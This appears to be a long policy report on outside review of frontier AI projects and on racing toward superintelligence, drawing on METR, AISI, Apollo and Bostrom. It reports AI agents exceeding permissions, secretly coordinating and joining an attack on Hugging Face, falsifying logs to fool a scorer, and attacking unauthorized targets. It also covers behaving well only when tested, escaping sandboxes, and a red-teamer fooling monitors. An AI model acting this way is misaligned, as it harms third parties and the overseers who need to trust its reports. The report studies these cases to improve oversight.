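These findings are good evidence that developers overlook things. But a vulnerability of this kind is easy to recognise once somebody has exploited it. The team building a superintelligence is more worried about a system that has the wrong goals and may have reason to hide them.

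### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* addressed that danger more directly. Its researchers asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information, including how the companies used those models. They considered what the agents could do, whether the agents would attempt something harmful, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

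METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

To assess agents' motives, METR relied mostly on real misbehaviour, drawn from public reports, private disclosures by companies, and cases of agents cheating on its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

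To test Anthropic's safeguards, the METR employee who spent three weeks inside the company played a rogue AI and tried to get past the software that monitors its agents. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But he could plan in private, while the models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR judged that monitors able to read his notes would have caught him almost immediately.

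METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Reviewers could therefore say that a particular disaster was out of reach, which is more than Soares's argument would lead one to expect. They could say this because the agents were bad at stealth and reasoned in words. The conclusion would stop holding if either changed, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months."

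The study has other gaps. METR had to rely on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and the companies could redact what they shared. METR also counted the absence of known incidents as evidence, which is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an incident. The report appeared in May but described models from February and March.

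### What investigators learned from an attack

METR's warning gained some support in July, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research. The incident does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself to test their hacking ability, but nobody had permitted them to cooperate or to attack another company.

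Reviewers had foreseen this kind of trouble but missed its start. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR published its risk report that month, but the report's evidence ended in March.

The inquiry also shows how much the evidence reviewers receive can affect what they find.

| Date in 2026 | Progress of the inquiry |
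|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 29–31 July | METR agrees terms with OpenAI and makes its first visit. It starts with about 80 records of individual agents' work and later receives about 200 more |
| 5–6 August | On a second visit, METR studies the same records and finds signs that they cover only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | On a third visit, METR receives a much fuller set, which brings the total to about 1,300 |
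| 26 August | METR publishes its report |

OpenAI had chosen the first records by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete they were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the records held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. This is the clearest example of outsiders correcting the company's understanding of the incident.

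The fuller set changed the findings by showing that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 such records, about 7% of the set, which an earlier search for deception had missed. All the cases it found were small experiments that seemed aimed at fooling an automated scorer rather than people. Even so, investigators depend on those records. An inquiry that ended after the second visit would have missed the falsification.

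METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI had already worked out, because its own investigation was still under way and METR did not see the company's report before publication.

The outside reviewers began work 16 days after the attack ended and published 44 days after it ended, although they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. That delay is tolerable when people can stop the agents and repair the damage, but a review that late would be useless against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

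The agreed scope left out several important questions, so METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR's earlier proposal for such inquiries did include the causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

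The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour sound more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of Sol. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

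More human reviewers would have helped, which supports the case for open verification. But even a large crowd would struggle to read more than a thousand records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Both crowds and small teams will probably need AI systems to find the passages worth reading, and will then have to decide how far to trust those systems.

### When outside tests contradict the developer

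Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested whether the model would attack software that had nothing to do with its task. AISI ran the test in a simulation, so the model could not reach real systems. AISI also switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity to see what the model would do without them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack that nobody had asked for, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply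 was probably automated.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite, and OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable outside findings, although the longer system card described them.

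Both sets of results could be accurate, because they came from different situations. A developer may fix the behaviour its own tests measure but leave a similar fault elsewhere, which a second tester can find by designing different situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

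AISI's result has weaknesses too. The institute's main concern is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. It might have been more willing to attack because it thought nothing was real, or it might have behaved better because it suspected a test. Ordinary users should also see much less of this behaviour with the filters on. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real software. The comparison with the older models is more useful because all three faced the same test, though newer models may be better at recognising simulations.

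AISI had used information from earlier incidents to find these failures. It warned that a full assessment would also have to detect failures that had not occurred in previous models, and called this an urgent and open technical problem. Such failures seem especially likely in a system unlike any built before.

Reviewers can also badly misjudge how capable a system is. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it thought no model released in 2026 would break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI thinks the model can probably do more than the test showed, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Errors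 like these would be serious in a safety case that depended on a dangerous system being unable to do something.

The tests can be dangerous. In another exercise, with seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave agents internet access to make the test realistic, and some of them took actions it had not authorised. AISI published an account of what went wrong. Outsiders who run a superintelligence to learn how it behaves would face the same problem, and the harm could be much greater.

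### Why the finished model may be the wrong thing to test

A model that can recognise tests may pass them by behaving well only when it is tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 30% of other situations. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 6% of the tests they run, and if it recognises all of them, they will see none. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 6% more precisely but would not reveal the 30% rate.

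Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put awareness of testing at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in later experimental models. Because these are different models, the figures do not give a precise rate of growth. More worryingly, covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed this awareness and fell when they strengthened it. At least some good behaviour in tests therefore seems to depend on the model knowing that it is being tested.

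For this reason, Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads, wants evaluators to look back at the training run. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape a careful evaluator only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything flagrant while people have effective oversight. Its reasoning must also be so hard to understand that people cannot work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

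Reviewers who test only the finished model might miss a problem that was visible in an earlier version. Halfway through training, for example, a model might write openly about pleasing the scorer in order to protect its own goals. Later training might stop it from writing this without changing the goals.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training. Scheming could emerge in a form that nobody can detect at any stage. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge outside an experiment, so evaluators cannot check whether their methods would find one. Apollo still thinks easier detection is plausible enough to justify starting now, and wants developers and evaluators to practise on old training runs or small parts of new ones.

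Apollo's proposal includes an audit of working practices, which it calls a process review. Developers often see something alarming during training and correct it, for example by repairing a faulty scorer or by training the model on examples of better-looking reasoning. Each correction can be sensible, but developers who keep training on better-looking reasoning until nothing alarming appears may have taught the model to hide the problem. The finished model and even the training data might look fine. The evidence would be in what staff noticed and how they responded, so Apollo wants developers to log this and show the log to outsiders. It concedes that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

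Apollo also explains why the developer might not look for this fault itself. The developer has a strong reason to investigate cheating that makes its model less useful, and its own engineers will usually be better at finding the cause than outsiders. It has much less reason to investigate scheming that doesn't hurt the product. Outside review may therefore be most useful for the faults that are hardest to detect.

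Reviewers could rely less on a model's behaviour by looking inside it. Apollo Research argues that evaluators gain more assurance from understanding why a model behaves well than from only seeing that it does. That would be a great improvement if researchers could read the reasons reliably. Until they can, a clean report on a very capable model will leave open whether the model had no faults or hid them from reviewers.

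### What cryptography suggests

Cryptographers have much more experience of outside review, and treat attacks on each other's designs as a normal part of the job. A participant in the old forum discussion recommended their method for AI, but doubted that a project would have enough people and money for it. Another suggested a cheaper version, in which one team tries to show that a design could work and a second tries to show that it couldn't. The teams might then swap roles.

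The best-known success produced AES, the cipher in Bernstein's experiment. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for the government's ageing standard cipher. Many people had distrusted the old cipher because its designers had kept the reasons for parts of it secret. This time, entrants had to publish their designs in full. NIST accepted 15, and the competing teams tried to break them. Several well-known cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry during the conference where the company presented it.

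NIST chose five finalists in 1999, invited the public to spend another round attacking them, and picked a design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in 2000. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Two decades later, nobody had published a practical attack on the full cipher.

SIKE is a method for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers entered it in another NIST competition in 2017. It relied on a mathematical problem that cryptographers had studied since 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it among a few candidates for further study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

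The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The necessary knowledge existed before SIKE did, but the people who had it were not looking at SIKE. This supports the advocates of openness, since a small panel of confidential reviewers would have been even less likely to include the right person. But it also shows that a fatal flaw can go undiscovered for years after publication. SIKE even had a sound proof that breaking it would be as hard as solving the underlying mathematical problem, but that problem turned out to be easy.

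AI projects could copy the incentives of these competitions. Rivals gained prestige by breaking a design, and the designers knew that somebody would try. An AI company could pay several teams for each serious fault they find, or let competitors' researchers attack its safety case. Reviewers with different backgrounds would be more useful than many reviewers with the same background.

Other advantages of cryptography are harder to reproduce. When Castryck and Decru said they had broken SIKE, anyone could run their program and watch it recover the key. Evidence of bad goals in an AI system is usually more ambiguous, as the disagreement over Astra shows. A cipher also behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. And cryptographers can publish a cipher without giving anything away, because its security depends on a secret key, whereas publishing the design of a superintelligence would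 give a rival what it wants.

The biggest difference is that users can replace a broken cipher, while a misaligned superintelligence might prevent its developers from replacing it. NIST, for example, dropped SIKE. Some companies had already tried it in their software, but they had combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. A broken cipher can still do lasting harm if somebody has recorded old messages.

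## How long a project can afford to wait

A participant in the old forum discussion said that whoever is first able to launch a superintelligence has to weigh the chance that they have made a mistake against the chance that somebody else launches an unsafe AI while they are still checking. The participant did not say how to weigh these risks, but a simple model can at least show which beliefs matter most. The model below was made for this report, and all its inputs are invented.

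It extends the earlier comparison between waiting and launching, and uses four numbers:

- p is the chance of disaster if the project runs its design now.
- q is the chance of disaster if it runs the design after review.
- r is the chance of disaster if the rival runs its own design first.
- S is the chance that no rival arrives during the review.

If the team runs its design now, the risk is p. If it waits, there is a chance S that the rival stays away, which leaves a risk of q, and a chance 1 − S that the rival gets there first, which brings a risk of r. Waiting is therefore safer when

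Sq + (1 − S)r < p

The left side equals r − S(r − q), so the condition is the same as S(r − q) > r − p. If the rival's design is more dangerous than the reviewed one, r − q is positive and both sides can be divided by it:

S > (r − p)/(r − q)

If review reduces the risk, the right side is below 1, and the team should accept some chance of losing its lead. If review does not reduce the risk, the right side is 1, and waiting is not worthwhile. If the team's unreviewed design is as dangerous as the rival's, the right side is zero, and the team should wait no matter how close the rival is.

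### From a probability to a number of weeks

S falls as the review gets longer. The easiest assumption is that a rival who has not finished yet is equally likely to finish in any coming week. S then halves each time the rival's median arrival time passes, which is the time by which the rival has an even chance of having finished. If that time is m and the review takes t, then S = 2^(−t/m), and the longest review worth waiting for is

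t = m × log₂[(r − q)/(r − p)]

If a team's risk is 30% now and would be 10% after review, and its rival's risk is 60%, then S must exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The logarithm is 0.74, so the review can last up to about 0.74 times the rival's median arrival time. Under the other two sets of beliefs in the table, the limit is only 0.10 times the median in the second row and 2.3 times the median in the third.

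| Risk now, after review, and from the rival | S must exceed | Longest review if the rival's median is 7 weeks | If it is 4 months | If it is a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 60% | 5 weeks | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5%, 1%, 60% | 93% | 5 days | 12 days | 5 weeks |
| 90%, 70%, 95% | 20% | 16 weeks | 9 months | 2 years 4 months |

The team in the opening example faced a six-month review with a rival four months behind. If four months is the rival's median arrival time and the first row is right, waiting six months would raise the overall risk from 30% to 42%. If evaluators do most of the review during training and only two months remain, waiting would lower the risk to 25%, even with a 29% chance of being overtaken in those two months. That chance would be zero if the team knew that the rival needed exactly four months, so uncertainty about the rival's timing is a reason to keep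 the review short.

A steady arrival rate is probably the wrong assumption for a rival that clearly has months of work left. With such a rival, the first weeks of a review would be safer than the formula implies, and the later weeks more dangerous.

A team with little time might also do better with an incomplete review. Suppose the rival's median is seven weeks and a full five-week review would cut the team's own risk from 30% to 10%. Allowing for the chance that the rival finishes first, the overall risk falls only slightly, to 29.5%. A two-week review that cut the team's risk only to 20% would bring the overall risk down to 27%. Reviewers should therefore look first for flaws that are both likely and quick to find.

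### Where the four answers differ

Many of the disagreements between the four answers are about these inputs. Defenders of speed and secrecy would choose something like the second row. They fear the rival and think the careful team's risk is already small, so even a review that removed four-fifths of that risk would not justify much delay. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the third row, though they would put all three risks higher. If the careful team is nearly as dangerous as its rival, being overtaken adds little risk.

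Supporters of openness expect many reviewers to lower q further than a small team could, and Plan A would also slow the rival to keep S close to 1. Supporters of confidential review mostly try to shorten the wait. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead depends on S, but a team also needs to consider p, because a project with a very dangerous design should wait even if its lead is small.

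Other disagreements are harder to express in the formula. A team that fears what a rival would do with a working superintelligence can count that outcome as a disaster and raise r, but Kokotajlo's worry about power applies to the careful team too. Soares doubts that reviewers could recognise a safe design. If he is right, q is about the same as p, and the formula favours launching at once. Soares would instead conclude that nobody should launch, but the formula doesn't include that option.

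The most worrying error is underestimating p. Suppose the first row is correct, the team believes the second, and the rival's median arrival time is a year. A three-month review would cut the overall risk from 30% to 18%, even with a 16% chance that the rival arrives first. The team would calculate that it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, so they would skip the review. Outside review is one of the few ways to find out that an estimate of p is too low, but a team that underestimates p will think the delay is too dangerous. The team's mistaken figures would still justify a wait of up to five weeks, which might be long enough for outsiders to challenge the estimate.

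### How long reviews take

METR needed only three weeks for its first embedded exercise, at Anthropic, and published the results on 26 March 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report* took longer, from February to May, partly because of the companies' redactions.

A project that only wants to know whether to proceed can act on what reviewers tell it before they publish anything, so the three weeks may be the relevant figure. If the project also wants to reassure the public or persuade a rival to hold back, it has to wait for a report that others can read.

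Reviewers also need time to check repairs. In the three-week exercise at OpenAI, they found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes when they published in October, although the exercise had taken place earlier in the year.

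With the beliefs in the first row, a three-week review is worthwhile if the rival's median arrival time is seven weeks. A review as long as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would be worthwhile only if the median were at least 15 weeks. None of these reviews tried to establish whether a superintelligence would be safe, a much broader question that would presumably take longer to answer.

### How large the leads are

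The best public figures on how long leads last come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the top model changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

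Epoch has also measured how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch found the previous October.

If the rival's median arrival time were seven weeks, a project that waited 11 weeks would have a 66% chance of being overtaken. If the median were four months, the chance would be 35%. But neither seven weeks nor four months is a measurement of how far a rival is from superintelligence.

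A model can lose first place to a newer model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and seven weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The margins can also be too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and the confidence interval for each score is more than 10 points wide. Epoch also dates models from their release, but companies now do much of their AI research with models they have not released.

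The open-weight gap measures how long followers take to match something that already exists. They know it is possible, and can often learn how to do it from the leader's products and papers. Reaching superintelligence first would be harder, so a follower that is always four months behind on benchmarks might be years from building it alone. It might also have superintelligence within days if it stole the design.

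Leads may also behave differently once AI systems do most of the research. Planned Obsolescence notes that if capabilities rise steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage. A team in that position could perhaps spend longer on review than today's leads suggest, though it would also have a more dangerous system to review. The index doesn't measure how careful each developer is, so r would remain unknown even with a good measure of the gap.

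### What slowing down cost in 2026

OpenAI held back parts of its work twice in 2026 after its agents broke out of their test environments, and it shelved a finished model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
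| 28 August | Restarted the large run, but kept some smaller experiments on hold |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training after 11 days |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the shutdown to July. OpenAI says the pause did not halt all research. Some work took longer than two weeks to restart, with the large run resuming more than five weeks after the shutdown.

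OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but the company gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The delays probably cost it more. OpenAI will also have to keep paying for its new monitoring.

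Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join OpenAI's pause at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping. Anthropic has since held back its own releases and training, so any advantage it gained over the summer may not have lasted.

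OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was shorter but covered more. The company stopped training its models and running them internally until it had tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up to get out of their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, which many websites use to compress data. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

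So 11 days were enough to find and fix several serious weaknesses. But this was a company testing itself, and it was testing whether it could contain its models. It would be much harder to find out in 11 days whether a model had the wrong goals.

OpenAI had expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made those faults more dangerous. OpenAI said it wanted the model to be better at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done.

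GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1, came out on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is the company's own claim about one benchmark, but OpenAI probably had not fallen far behind. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had postponed its public listing until the next year, though Bloomberg does not attribute that to the pauses.

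OpenAI complained of a competitive disadvantage, and it may have lost customers or research time without outsiders being able to tell. Still, by mid-November there was no public sign that a rival had taken a decisive lead as a result. That is encouraging for those who want companies to accept delays of a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about the final step to superintelligence, because OpenAI was risking sales and its position in the industry, and had no reason to expect a rival to launch a superintelligence during those 11 days.

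### The cost of delay without a rival

Waiting would have a downside even if there were only one project. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. By that measure, people should accept any risk up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

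These limits are so high partly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations also matter, extinction is a far greater loss, and much longer delays can make sense. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 could benefit from an early launch, finds Bostrom's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A defender of Bostrom's paper replied online that governments usually give little weight even to living people in other countries, so Bostrom's standard is broader than theirs.

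When safety work can reduce the risk over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because a short wait is enough, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little.

For a review that takes months, deaths from ordinary causes are a weaker reason to hurry than the rival is. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 31 million would die during a six-month review, or roughly 0.4% of everyone alive. A review that cut the chance of human extinction from 30% to 10% would save 50 times that many people in expectation, and one that cut it from 5% to 1% would save ten times as many. Ordinary deaths are a much stronger argument against a ban that lasts for decades.

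Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year before slowing. He therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before launching it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Reviewers can do some work earlier without reducing the project's lead, but if he is right, a project should do most of its waiting between building the system and launching it.

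Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023. The models of 2023 could do little deceiving or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under the beliefs in the table's first row, a project could justify waiting a year by itself only if its rival's median arrival time was at least about 16 months away. To justify waiting two years, that time would have to be almost three years away. Those leads are much longer than any Epoch has measured recently, which helps explain why Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate.

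A pause at the wrong time can also do harm. Bostrom warns that people who think an early pause was pointless may refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. Work may move to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends.

### When a review finds a flaw

The 10% risk after review in the table's first row assumes that the team can fix whatever the reviewers find. Suppose the 30% risk before review is the chance that the design has a fatal flaw, and reviewers would find two-thirds of such flaws. They then have a 20% chance of finding one. If the team cannot fix it and decides not to launch, the rival may eventually launch instead, with its 60% risk. That adds 12 percentage points to the 10% risk from missed flaws, for a total of 22%. A review would then be worth waiting for only if it took less than about a third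 of the rival's median arrival time, or two and a half weeks if the median is seven.

The value of finding a flaw depends on how quickly the team can repair it, and on whether the rival can be stopped. GPT-6.1 Astra is a hopeful example, since OpenAI had a replacement ready within two months. But nobody knows whether a flaw in a superintelligence would be as easy to repair, or whether the team could tell that the repair had worked.

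A team also does not have to choose a launch date in advance. Bostrom models a project that does not know how dangerous its system is and at first considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. It runs a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working on safety if they do not.

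Without safety work between tests, passing one test would lower the average risk in this example from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the risk to about 80%. Two or three tests could therefore change the decision. But this depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones, and a system that recognises tests could pass them all. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

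A project's team may also accept more risk than other people would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction. A review that makes a design look safer could similarly lead a team to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

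### When the rival reacts

The calculation treats the rival's arrival time as fixed, but a rival that learns of the review may change its plans. If it starts working twice as fast, its median arrival time halves, and so does the longest review the team has time for. If it pauses for as long as the team does, the team can finish its review without losing any of its lead.

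## How openness changes the race

A rival that learns of a review might speed up because it has picked up some of the leader's methods, or because it has learned only how far ahead the leader is and decided to take more risks to catch up. Researchers have modelled both effects and disagree about when secrecy makes a race safer.

### What a project might share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers how openness would affect two long-term problems: alignment, and getting whoever controls very advanced AI to serve the common good. He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, so his main worry is the last stretch before superintelligence. He argues that the effect of openness depends on what a project shares.

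| What the project shares | What Bostrom expects |
|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | More developers get close to the front, so the leader has less room to slow down |
| Data | He gives no separate verdict. But once algorithms are public, data and computing power are the main advantages left, so sharing data would presumably narrow the gap further |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, as long as they do not reveal too much else |
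| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed. Society can prepare and governments can step in, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to gain from the project's success have less reason to cut corners |

His central argument is that in a close race, any safety method that delays a team may cause it to lose. In his example, a team has a working AI but needs another six months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. If its competitors have the same algorithms, taking those six months may give the lead to a less careful team. A safety measure that reduces performance, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower, may have the same effect.

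The team in the opening example had a four-month lead and could shorten its wait to two months by starting the review early. If it published its code, its lead would shrink to the time its rival needed to copy the design, and even a two-month wait might be too long.

Openness also increases the number of competitors. Suppose each competitor has a 10% chance of being willing to launch without adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

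Bostrom also thinks outsiders might help safety more than capability. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because everyone benefits from it, whereas developers gain most from a more capable product. He notes that the opposite could be true for an unusually conscientious team, since outsiders might dilute its concern for safety. And because safety researchers would probably share much of their work anyway, a policy of publishing everything might mostly speed up work on capability.

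A project could start out open and become secretive later, since anything it publishes many years before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway. But this would undermine one of the best reasons for openness, which is to convince rivals that they will share in the benefits even if they lose. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise that the project can drop when it matters.

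He favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Embedded evaluators do roughly this. He calls his conclusions tentative, and they rest on argument rather than measurements of how developers behave.

A close race may not always be more dangerous than one with a wide gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This supports Bostrom's worry about helping rivals to catch up. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk if the rivals are bitter enemies.

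### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

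| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| Another team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e is 1. The letter µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins if µ is large.

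Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, because it gets s instead of (1 − e)s, so the gain is d × es/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it d/2. Neither team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss:

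es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If this is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. If µ and e are both 1, they choose a safety level of one half, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Both would do better if they could agree on complete safety, since each would still win half the time and the AI would always work. But either team could then gain by secretly cutting corners.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. A weak team takes the most risk because it seldom wins and so loses little by making its AI more dangerous.

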